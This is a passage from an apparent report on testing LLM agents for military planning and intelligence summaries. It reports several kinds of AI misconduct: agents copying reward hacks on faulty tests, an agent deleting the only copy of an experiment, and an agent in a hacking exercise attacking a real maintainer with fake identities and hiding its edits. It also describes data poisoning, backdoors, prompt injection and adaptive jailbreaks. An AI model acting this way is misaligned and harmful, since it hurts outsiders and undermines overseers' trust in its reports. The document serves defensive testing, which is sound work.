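To illustrate composability, they describe a planning agent that assigns supply, strikes and surveillance to three subagents. Suppose the supply plan sends fuel lorries over a bridge at 06:00 and the strike plan destroys that bridge at 05:00. Each plan is sound by itself, and the fault appears only when someone combines them.

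Supervision weakens when an officer has to approve proposals as fast as an agent produces them. The approval rate can rise because the agent improves or because the officer stops reading the proposals. Richard and colleagues leave testing supervision to future work.

### Why testers must judge the whole run

A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps an agent takes in one run. A bad trajectory may not show in the final page. If the brigade's agent confirms a grid reference by sending a battalion's position over an insecure channel, it will endanger the battalion even though the page is accurate.

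*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Its safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs that had passed. None was necessary for the task, and 75 per cent were irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment and still passed. The count is approximate because LLM judges decided which actions were unsafe, and they disagreed about this more than about anything else they judged. A keyword search missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions, so a simple automatic scan cannot replace reading the run.

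Less dramatic violations are much more common. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) checked whether agents that reached the right result in retail and airline tasks had also followed procedure and served the user properly. About 27 per cent of GPT-5's successful attempts failed at least one of these checks, as did 78 per cent of Mistral's in the airline tasks. A buyer who compared only final results could choose the wrong model.

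The brigade's testers therefore need requirements for the agent's steps as well as for the page. They might require the agent to ask the battalion before changing a grid reference, and never to send a message outside the brigade's network. Many sequences of steps could meet both requirements, so the testers can't simply compare each run with a single reference answer.

### What 50 steps do to reliability

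If an agent takes 50 independent steps, each 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. For 95 per cent of runs to be free of errors, each step would have to be about 99.9 per cent reliable. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a model of this kind, in which an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. With a 1 per cent risk at each step, half of all runs would fail within about 69 steps.

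The simple sum treats every error as final, but agents repair some of them. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5 per cent of the runs in which they made a mistake. Applying that rate to the 50-step task gives

0.605 + (0.395 × 0.305) ≈ 0.73,

so about 73 per cent of runs would end well. The recovery rate depends heavily on the task. After a mistake, software-engineering agents still succeeded 72 per cent of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but succeeded only 19 per cent of the time. These rates would put the 50-step figure at 89 and 68 per cent.

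Without an outside signal, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated struggle for survival, likewise found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled when nothing prompted them. The brigade's agent gets no error message when it drops "but not tanks", so the brigade should plan on a low recovery rate.

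Errors also tend to follow one another. In Rahman and colleagues' computer-use runs, the next step was wrong 5 per cent of the time after a correct step and 58 per cent of the time after a wrong one. Whether this changes the 60 per cent figure depends on what "99 per cent reliable" means. If 1 per cent of all steps are wrong and errors cluster this strongly, about 80 per cent of 50-step runs contain no error, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. The runs that do go wrong contain about 2.5 errors each, compared with 1.3 if errors were independent. But if 1 per cent is the chance of an error after a correct step, about 60 per cent of runs are still error-free, and clustering only adds errors to the runs that already contain one.

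Testing steps one at a time could also overstate an agent's accuracy. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments with two open models, comparing a short series of steps with one twice as long. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer series every time, and much of the loss came from longer lists in the prompt. Agents may also repeat their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that 20 to 48 per cent of failures on three benchmarks were of this kind, although it notes that judging individual steps on those tasks is subjective.

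Researchers disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure at each step changes as a task goes on. Ord abandoned the constant-risk model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk falls. Zhao shows that this conclusion cannot be established from the data behind it, which are success rates on tasks of different lengths. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a step and the other half 5 per cent. The average risk at the first step is about 2.6 per cent. After 50 steps, most of the higher-risk tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving runs is about 0.5 per cent, even though the risk for each task has stayed the same.

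This matters most for a buyer who wants high reliability. Ord notes that two curves fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99 per cent of the time differ by a factor of twenty. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and still lists whether any general theory can predict reliability over them as an open question. The brigade should therefore test complete runs of the length it expects in service, and use the 60 per cent calculation only as a first warning.

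### How memory changes the thing under test

An agent with memory can behave differently from one week to the next even when its software has not changed. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of the ships and aircraft around it. At each change of watch, the new officer inherits the agent's guesses along with its observations and cannot tell them apart. These guesses influence what the agent does next, and they did not exist when testers examined it, so test results can go out of date without any change that version control would record. Freezing the memory would keep the tested configuration but remove the continuity that the navy wanted.

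In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary use can make an agent less safe. Counting violations over time was not enough, because the agent's material could also change. When they ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, violations increased as the firm approached collapse and the emails became more sensitive. Violations also increased for an agent without memory.

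The researchers then saved copies of an agent's memory after different amounts of routine work, put the same questions to each copy, and compared the answers with those the same model gave without memory. Memory caused more violations as it grew, with no attacker involved. In one case, an agent had summarised two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. The highest violation rates came from questions chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot, so they do not show how often this happens in normal use. Randomly chosen questions produced lower rates but the same upward trend.

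Rewriting can also distort what an agent remembers. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed stored memories through repeated rounds of condensing and reports growing changes in when an event was supposed to happen and whether it was planned, uncertain or real. In the naval agent's picture, "may enter the strait tomorrow" could become "is entering the strait".

The brigade's testers could borrow the method of saved copies by running the same 100 sets of reports with the agent's memory from day 1, day 30 and day 60, and once with no memory. If errors increased, they would still have to find the note responsible. *DriftGuard* (2026) explains that this takes controlled interventions, in which testers neutralise one note and hold everything else fixed. That is practical in a laboratory but too slow to do for every note while the agent is working.

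### Parts that pass separately and fail together

Testers normally start with components and work up, checking at each level only what that level adds. This depends on a specification that fixes how the components interact, but two agents interact through whatever text one writes and the other interprets. If a subagent writes "road probably clear" and the coordinating agent passes on "road clear", a guess is reported as fact, and testing each agent separately would not have covered that exchange.

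Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. A planning staff is a different setting, but the result shows that a combination can have a weakness that tests of its parts barely reveal. Testing the whole assembly is therefore necessary, but it is harder. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

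Agents can also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Its instructions forbade cheating and told it to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated. When the record showed only honest work, 4 per cent did.

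Rejecting cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading to other agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. Among agents that received the warning, 20 per cent cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82 per cent when it was marked as accepted.

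Cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so starting a new session seems to remove most of the effect. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

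Most of Vaid's experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and began with a cheat the researcher had planted. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That is good evidence about one model on one kind of task, but models may rank differently elsewhere. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating spreads, and Vaid notes that in that study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Hu and colleagues add that the system could send more work to the cheating agents, and that cheats could survive when it combined several candidate answers.

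Military planning software could also contain a faulty test. Suppose it accepts any supply plan with a number in every fuel field, and one subagent enters a placeholder to pass. Vaid's results come only from programming, so they are not evidence that other subagents would copy the placeholder in a supply plan. The brigade could find out by planting such a plan in the shared record, marked "accepted", and counting how often other subagents copy it. Testing each subagent alone would not reveal this copying.

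### Narrower claims that testers could support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable". They set out ten narrower claims that cover every group of assumptions except supervisability and that testers could support as methods mature. Many of the methods are recent proposals that nobody has validated in command and control.

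One claim is that the agent is fit for a bounded mission. The brigade might trust its agent to prepare the morning page from its own units' reports and to question its battalions, but not to recommend routes or issue orders. These limits are the agent's operational design domain. A commander cannot list the conditions of a war as neatly as carmakers list weather, road types and speeds, and the enemy will try to create conditions that the list omits.

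Testers could also claim that they can recognise an unsafe or invalid trajectory even when the final answer looks acceptable, but this requires a lot of reading. A trial of 300 runs with 50 steps each produces 15,000 steps, which would take one person 500 hours to read at two minutes a step. LLM judges are so far a weak substitute for human readers. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tried found the first mistake in 27 per cent of software-engineering runs and 32 per cent of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that they trained on human-labelled runs did better, even on scientific tasks it had not trained on, but their study included no military tasks.

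An agent's written reasoning can also mislead LLM judges. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing this reasoning, but none of the agent's actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using LLM judges to decide which runs people should examine, but not to certify a system.

Rules checked before an action are easier to verify. Software between the agent and its tools compares each proposed action with a written rule and blocks any that breaks it. The rule might forbid messages outside the brigade's network, or require the commander's approval before anyone moves a screening unit. Testers can examine this software in the usual way, and it works even when the model is wrong. However, somebody has to write the rule in a form a program can check, which is possible for "do not move the screening unit without approval" but not for "support the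 main attack". The check also cannot stop a permitted action that is based on a false report.

Finally, testers can measure how much the agent's behaviour varies by running the same task repeatedly with the model, settings, tools and starting memory fixed, and recording how far the trajectories differ. Without this baseline, they cannot tell a real change from ordinary variation. If the agent queried the right battalion in 17 of 20 runs in March and 12 of 20 in June, the drop could easily be due to chance. The same drop in rate over 100 runs, from 85 to 60, would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The baseline applies only to the tasks and memory that the testers used, and a steady average can hide a few tasks on which the agent is erratic.

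Richard and colleagues recommend reopening the assurance of a whole multi-agent system whenever an agent joins or the structure changes. If the contractor added a subagent to check routes, the brigade would have to retest the whole team of agents, even if the subagent had passed all its own tests.

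## How can an adversary change what the model does?

So far, the errors in the brigade's trials have been accidental. An enemy who learns that the commander relies on an LLM will want to cause errors deliberately, and can try to do so in four places.

| Point of attack | What the attacker does | What a defender's test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plants material that makes the trained model misbehave (data poisoning) | How often the model misbehaves with a suspected trigger in the input, and how often without it |
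| Weights (the model's parameters) and fine-tuning | Changes the weights, or the examples a contractor trains the model on | Whether the model file matches the supplier's, and what changed after fine-tuning |
| Documents the model reads | Hides instructions in them (prompt injection) | How often the system does what the attacker wanted, and whether the user could tell |
| The user's prompt | Words a request so as to get round the model's restrictions (a jailbreak) | How often the model fulfils requests it should refuse |

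Ordinary deception is a separate problem. If a villager lies to a patrol about a minefield, a good summariser reports what the villager said, and the intelligence staff have to decide whether to believe it.

### Poisoned training data

Much pretraining text comes from the public web, so an attacker can add to it without breaking into any system. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1 per cent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

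In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents to corrupt a larger model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. This was so even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training data.

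The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share during fine-tuning, when a defence contractor is likely to add its own data. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They measured how often each model misbehaved with the trigger, how often it behaved normally without it, and how often it behaved normally when the input contained a similar phrase. An attacker wants all three figures close to 100 per cent, because such a model seems normal to anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

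These results are weaker evidence about commercial LLMs. The leading ones are much larger than the largest model tested, which had 13 billion parameters, and it is simpler to train a model to produce gibberish than to omit a load limit whenever a report names a certain village. The backdoor also slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text alone. Still, a ministry should no longer count on the quantity of clean data to protect it.

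Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small LLM, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists to the training data, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this larger set answered in German 72 per cent of the time when an ordinary question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training does not explain the result.

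One possible explanation is that the model's tendency to use German works like the sum of two learned numbers, one for "this is a list task" and one for "Michael is here". The poisoned lists always have both features, so they determine only the total, and training tends to assign it to the task. An ordinary question from Michael isn't a list task, so the model's answer doesn't change. Training on clean lists, which have the task but neither Michael nor the German influence, pushes the task's number towards zero, so the number for Michael has to make up the whole total.

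The hypothetical vehicle classifier could have the same weakness. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits and labelled them all as 7. The small image classifier they trained misclassified other patched digits as 7s about 10 per cent of the time. After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits to the training data, that rate rose to about 60 per cent, and the classifier almost never made the same error on digits without the patch.

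Suppose the brigade's contractor buys 3,000 example summaries and checks them by fine-tuning a trial model on that batch alone. The trial model behaves well, so the contractor mixes the batch with the brigade's own summaries, which are clean and similar in form. Clarke and colleagues saw the strongest effect in this kind of mixture. A model can sometimes learn a backdoor without clean data (one Google model learned the German backdoor from a large enough set of poisoned lists alone), so checking batches separately still catches some poison. But testers also need to examine the model that will go into service, after it has trained on the final mixture.

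### Why a clean test cannot rule out a backdoor

Even tests of the final model can miss a backdoor. A trial that never includes the trigger provides no evidence about how the model will behave when a report contains it. The rare combination of place names described earlier poses the same problem.

Trying possible triggers one by one is impractical. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion candidates, and testing one a second would take more than 30,000 years. Testers may sometimes produce some of the bad behaviour with an input that only resembles the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues used a whole set of instructions as the trigger, a different but similar set produced part of the bad behaviour. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, however, phrases similar to the trigger generally had no effect.

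Testers can still check the most plausible triggers, such as the names of places, units and weapons. They would run the model on pairs of report sets that differ only in the suspected trigger and compare the resulting pages. A large, repeatable difference reveals a problem. If they find none, they can claim in the assurance case that 5,000 named candidates had no effect, which is much narrower than claiming that the model has no backdoor.

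The enemy also has to get the trigger into the input. This is easier with the summariser than with most systems, because soldiers report what the enemy says and writes.

### Altered weights

An attacker who can replace the weights file can change what the model does without poisoning any training data. The standard protection is a checksum, a short code that software computes from the file and that changes if the file changes. The brigade can compute the checksum of its copy and compare it with the one the supplier published. A match shows that the brigade has the file the supplier released, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in that file.

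A ministry may prefer an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because it can then keep its reports on its own computers. But whoever runs such a model can also remove its refusals. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, therefore treats its tests of misuse through prompts as a lower bound on possible misuse. An enemy can also download the same model and practise attacks on it in private.

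### Instructions hidden in the reports

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for nearly thirty years. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C, its technical director for platforms research, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. An LLM receives its instructions and the data it works on as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. In his example, a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells a recruiter's LLM to approve the CV. Developers can train a model to prioritise its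 real instructions, or mark which text is data, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work. He calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an attacker can trick into using its authority on the attacker's behalf.

A lot of text from outside the brigade could reach the summariser. A soldier might copy out a captured order, translate an intercepted message or pass on an informant's note, and an enemy with a captured handset could write a whole report. All of this text enters the same prompt as the brigade's instructions. An attack can succeed by making the summary leave something out, even if everything in the summary is true.

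In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar case. A user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and hidden instructions in a marketing email tell the agent to mark a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. If the attack works, the user sees a normal-looking summary. This was one of 41 scenarios in a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer.

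Contestants beat every model at least some of the time. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still beat Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. More capable models were only slightly more robust on average, and with so few models the link could be due to chance. The brigade therefore can't infer from a high benchmark score that a model is secure.

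Keeping the name of the brigade's LLM secret would not help much either. The attacks that beat Opus worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models, while attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An enemy could develop its attacks on a robust commercial model and expect many of them to work on other models.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so a state's specialists could succeed more often per attempt. On the other hand, suppliers have since replaced most of the models, and most were tested with their step-by-step reasoning switched off.

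### Jailbreaks and the Chinese open-weight models

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. For the brigade, that means a disloyal soldier or someone at a captured terminal. The summariser offers little opportunity for this because users can't type questions into it, but a general chatbot offers much more. Loyal soldiers may also try jailbreaks if a supplier's restrictions block legitimate military work.

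NIST, a US government agency, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on both kinds of attack in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025). With a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

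The announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", which might make a reader suspect that its conclusion is political. But CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, is more mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. That search covered only one malicious task and one route. On misuse, the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked for working attacks on software and gave no reason for wanting them.

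A ministry therefore has to test the particular model, because its country of origin is a poor guide to how well it resists these attacks. CAISI's comparison also favours the American products in one respect, because it tested them with their suppliers' extra filters switched on but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. That suits a buyer who would run GLM-5.2 itself, but it does not separate the models' own resistance from the effect of the filters. The report also includes no test for backdoors, which would be the greatest worry about a model from a rival state.

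### Why attempts and adaptation matter

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks. When attackers could study each defence and adapt to it, the success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of the defences.

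CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a similar jump for one 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest previously known attack worked 11 per cent of the time, while the strongest new one, which testers developed for that model and then tried on fresh tasks, worked 81 per cent of the time. Newer models show the same pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost always failed, and attacks that adapted to the model's answers accounted for most of the successes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new filter stops the jailbreak behind that summer's US export controls in over 99 per cent of cases. That result is useful, but it covers only one known technique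 and is not evidence about how well the filter would stop a new one.

An adversary can make a prompt injection more likely to succeed by trying repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within a hundred. If attempts were independent, the success rate within n attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ, or 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. The real figures are lower, presumably because some targets resist every time. Testers therefore have to measure the hundred-attempt rate rather than calculate it from the rate for one attempt.

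A supplier could truthfully quote very different attack success rates for the same model, depending on the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards. The setting can matter more than the other two. Using Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent for 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the rate for 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent.

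Defences have improved a great deal during 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that its failure rate after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's general test was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for that model as 99.99 per cent resistance to direct attacks and 97.13 per cent resistance to instructions in outside material, which is the kind of attack the summariser faces.

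These results do not show that the models are immune. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with an attack success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a security company with an interest in finding weaknesses, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

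The security body OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the greatest threat to LLM applications, but Coker (2026) reported in August, in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, that real incidents remain limited. The limited number of incidents should give a defence ministry little comfort, because criminals may have easier ways to make money, while a wartime enemy might save a working attack until it matters most.

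### A security test for the summariser

The brigade's testers could prepare 20 sets of reports, each with a fact the commander needs and a passage the enemy might have written. An attack succeeds if the fact disappears or changes and the page still looks normal. The testers first run each set with a harmless passage, because the summariser will sometimes drop a fact with no help from anyone. They then give a red team the prompt and a private copy of the system to practise on. Suppose these are the results:

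| Attempts allowed per set | Successes with known public attacks | Successes with tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 10 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 100 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The commander should plan on the 9 successes in the bottom row, although the contractor could advertise the zero in the top one. The brigade produces only two summaries a day, but an enemy with a copy of the same LLM can practise as often as it likes and send only the attack that worked. The enemy probably won't have the brigade's exact prompt, so the bottom row is a pessimistic estimate, and the testers should also try the best attacks on sets the red team has never seen. With only twenty sets, 9 successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 23 to 68 per cent.

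Testers should count how many different attacks succeed, as well as the total number of successes. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that many successes may be repeats of a single attack, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. In the competition, 63 nearly identical entries worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. If the brigade's 9 successes all relied on one technique, blocking it might appear to fix the problem completely until the red team found another.

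### Limits on access and action

Nobody can make the LLM safe against every attack, so the brigade has to limit the damage a compromised one can do. David C recommends relying on ordinary software to constrain the system's actions, and cites the rule that an LLM processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. When the brigade's agent reads a report that quotes an enemy document, it should therefore be unable to send messages or change the list of units. It could still draft a question to a battalion for an officer to send.

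Testers can check such limits by replacing the LLM with a program that attempts the most harmful action available at every step. If the surrounding software stops that program from sending the brigade's position outside its network, it will also stop an LLM that tries the same actions because of a backdoor, an injection or a jailbreak. The testers don't have to invent attacks, guess the trigger or estimate the enemy's skill, so this test can support a much stronger claim than any attack success rate.

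The brigade can also limit how much of the page a hostile passage can affect. If the software gives the LLM one report at a time and assembles the page itself, a hostile report can corrupt only its own line. The LLM can then no longer detect contradictions between reports, so the software would have to place reports about the same bridge side by side for an officer to compare. Load limits that ordinary software copies from a set field never pass through the LLM, so hidden instructions cannot remove them.

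David C also recommends logging inputs, outputs and tool use, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may give them away. Logging works less well against an enemy who practises on a private copy of the model, because those failures don't appear in the brigade's logs.

Limiting the LLM's actions protects the brigade's messages and files, but not the page it writes. An LLM that can only write can still leave out a minefield, and the commander may then send a company through it. David C writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM. The commander could use the page for routine matters and have an officer read the original reports before any decision about a route or a strike, but this would lose some of the time the summariser was meant to save.

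## Will the model behave in service as it did under test?

Even without enemy interference, the brigade's summariser may behave differently on operations than it did in trials, because conditions in service are different and because a model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested.

A model's error rate can change with conditions even if the model stays the same. In the brigade's first trial, the error rate was 20 per cent in busy periods, 5 per cent in quiet ones and 6.5 per cent overall. If half the periods in the next campaign are busy, the overall rate will rise to 12.5 per cent. The testers can correct for that because they recorded the two rates separately, but not for something no trial included, such as a battalion that starts dictating its reports.

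More can differ between test and service when the model is an agent. In a trial, a tester playing the battalion answers the agent's question within a minute. On operations, the battalion may not answer for three hours, and nobody has seen what the agent does during a wait that long.

### How models show that they recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers look for it by reading the reasoning that many LLMs write before they act, or by asking the model afterwards what the task was for.

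In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both could tell a test from real use. AISI warned that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

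A test can overstate the danger if the model infers that its surroundings are simulated, because it may then take actions that it would not take against real people. If the model instead infers that someone is checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test will understate the danger.

### The incident of July 2026

AISI also tests how well models can hack by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such exercise, which it ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the suppliers' filters against cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other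 was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm.

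Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

### What the replays varied

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for AISI. When a task grows too long for a model to handle at once, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The researchers produced such a summary for the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They either let the model continue from each version, with simulated responses and no internet connection, or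 asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking. It did so in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit order therefore worked far better than facts that implied the same conclusion. With only 25 runs, however, the true failure rate under that order could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. An operator would also normally put such an order in the model's main instructions, where it might have more effect.

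Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may shape a model's answers to direct questions better than its conduct in long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check. Whether or not this explanation is right, a tester who asks the brigade's agent if it would send a battalion's position over an insecure channel learns little about what it will do at step 40.

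Many of Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were bad. It cited a project file meant for AI coding assistants, but plenty of human programmers use such assistants. It also pointed out that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. Every reason the researchers judged invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would justify continuing. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect, on evidence they describe as indirect, that it comes from training that rewards finished tasks.

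A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Models also make such statements in ordinary work, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic. At that rate, an agent that ran twice a day would call its surroundings simulated about once every two months. Armed forces have a particular reason to check for this, because they design exercises to resemble operations, and an agent could mistake an operation for an exercise.

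### Why newer models looked better

The same researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a record of failed attempts.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back | Runs in which it stated that its tool results were fabricated |
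|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
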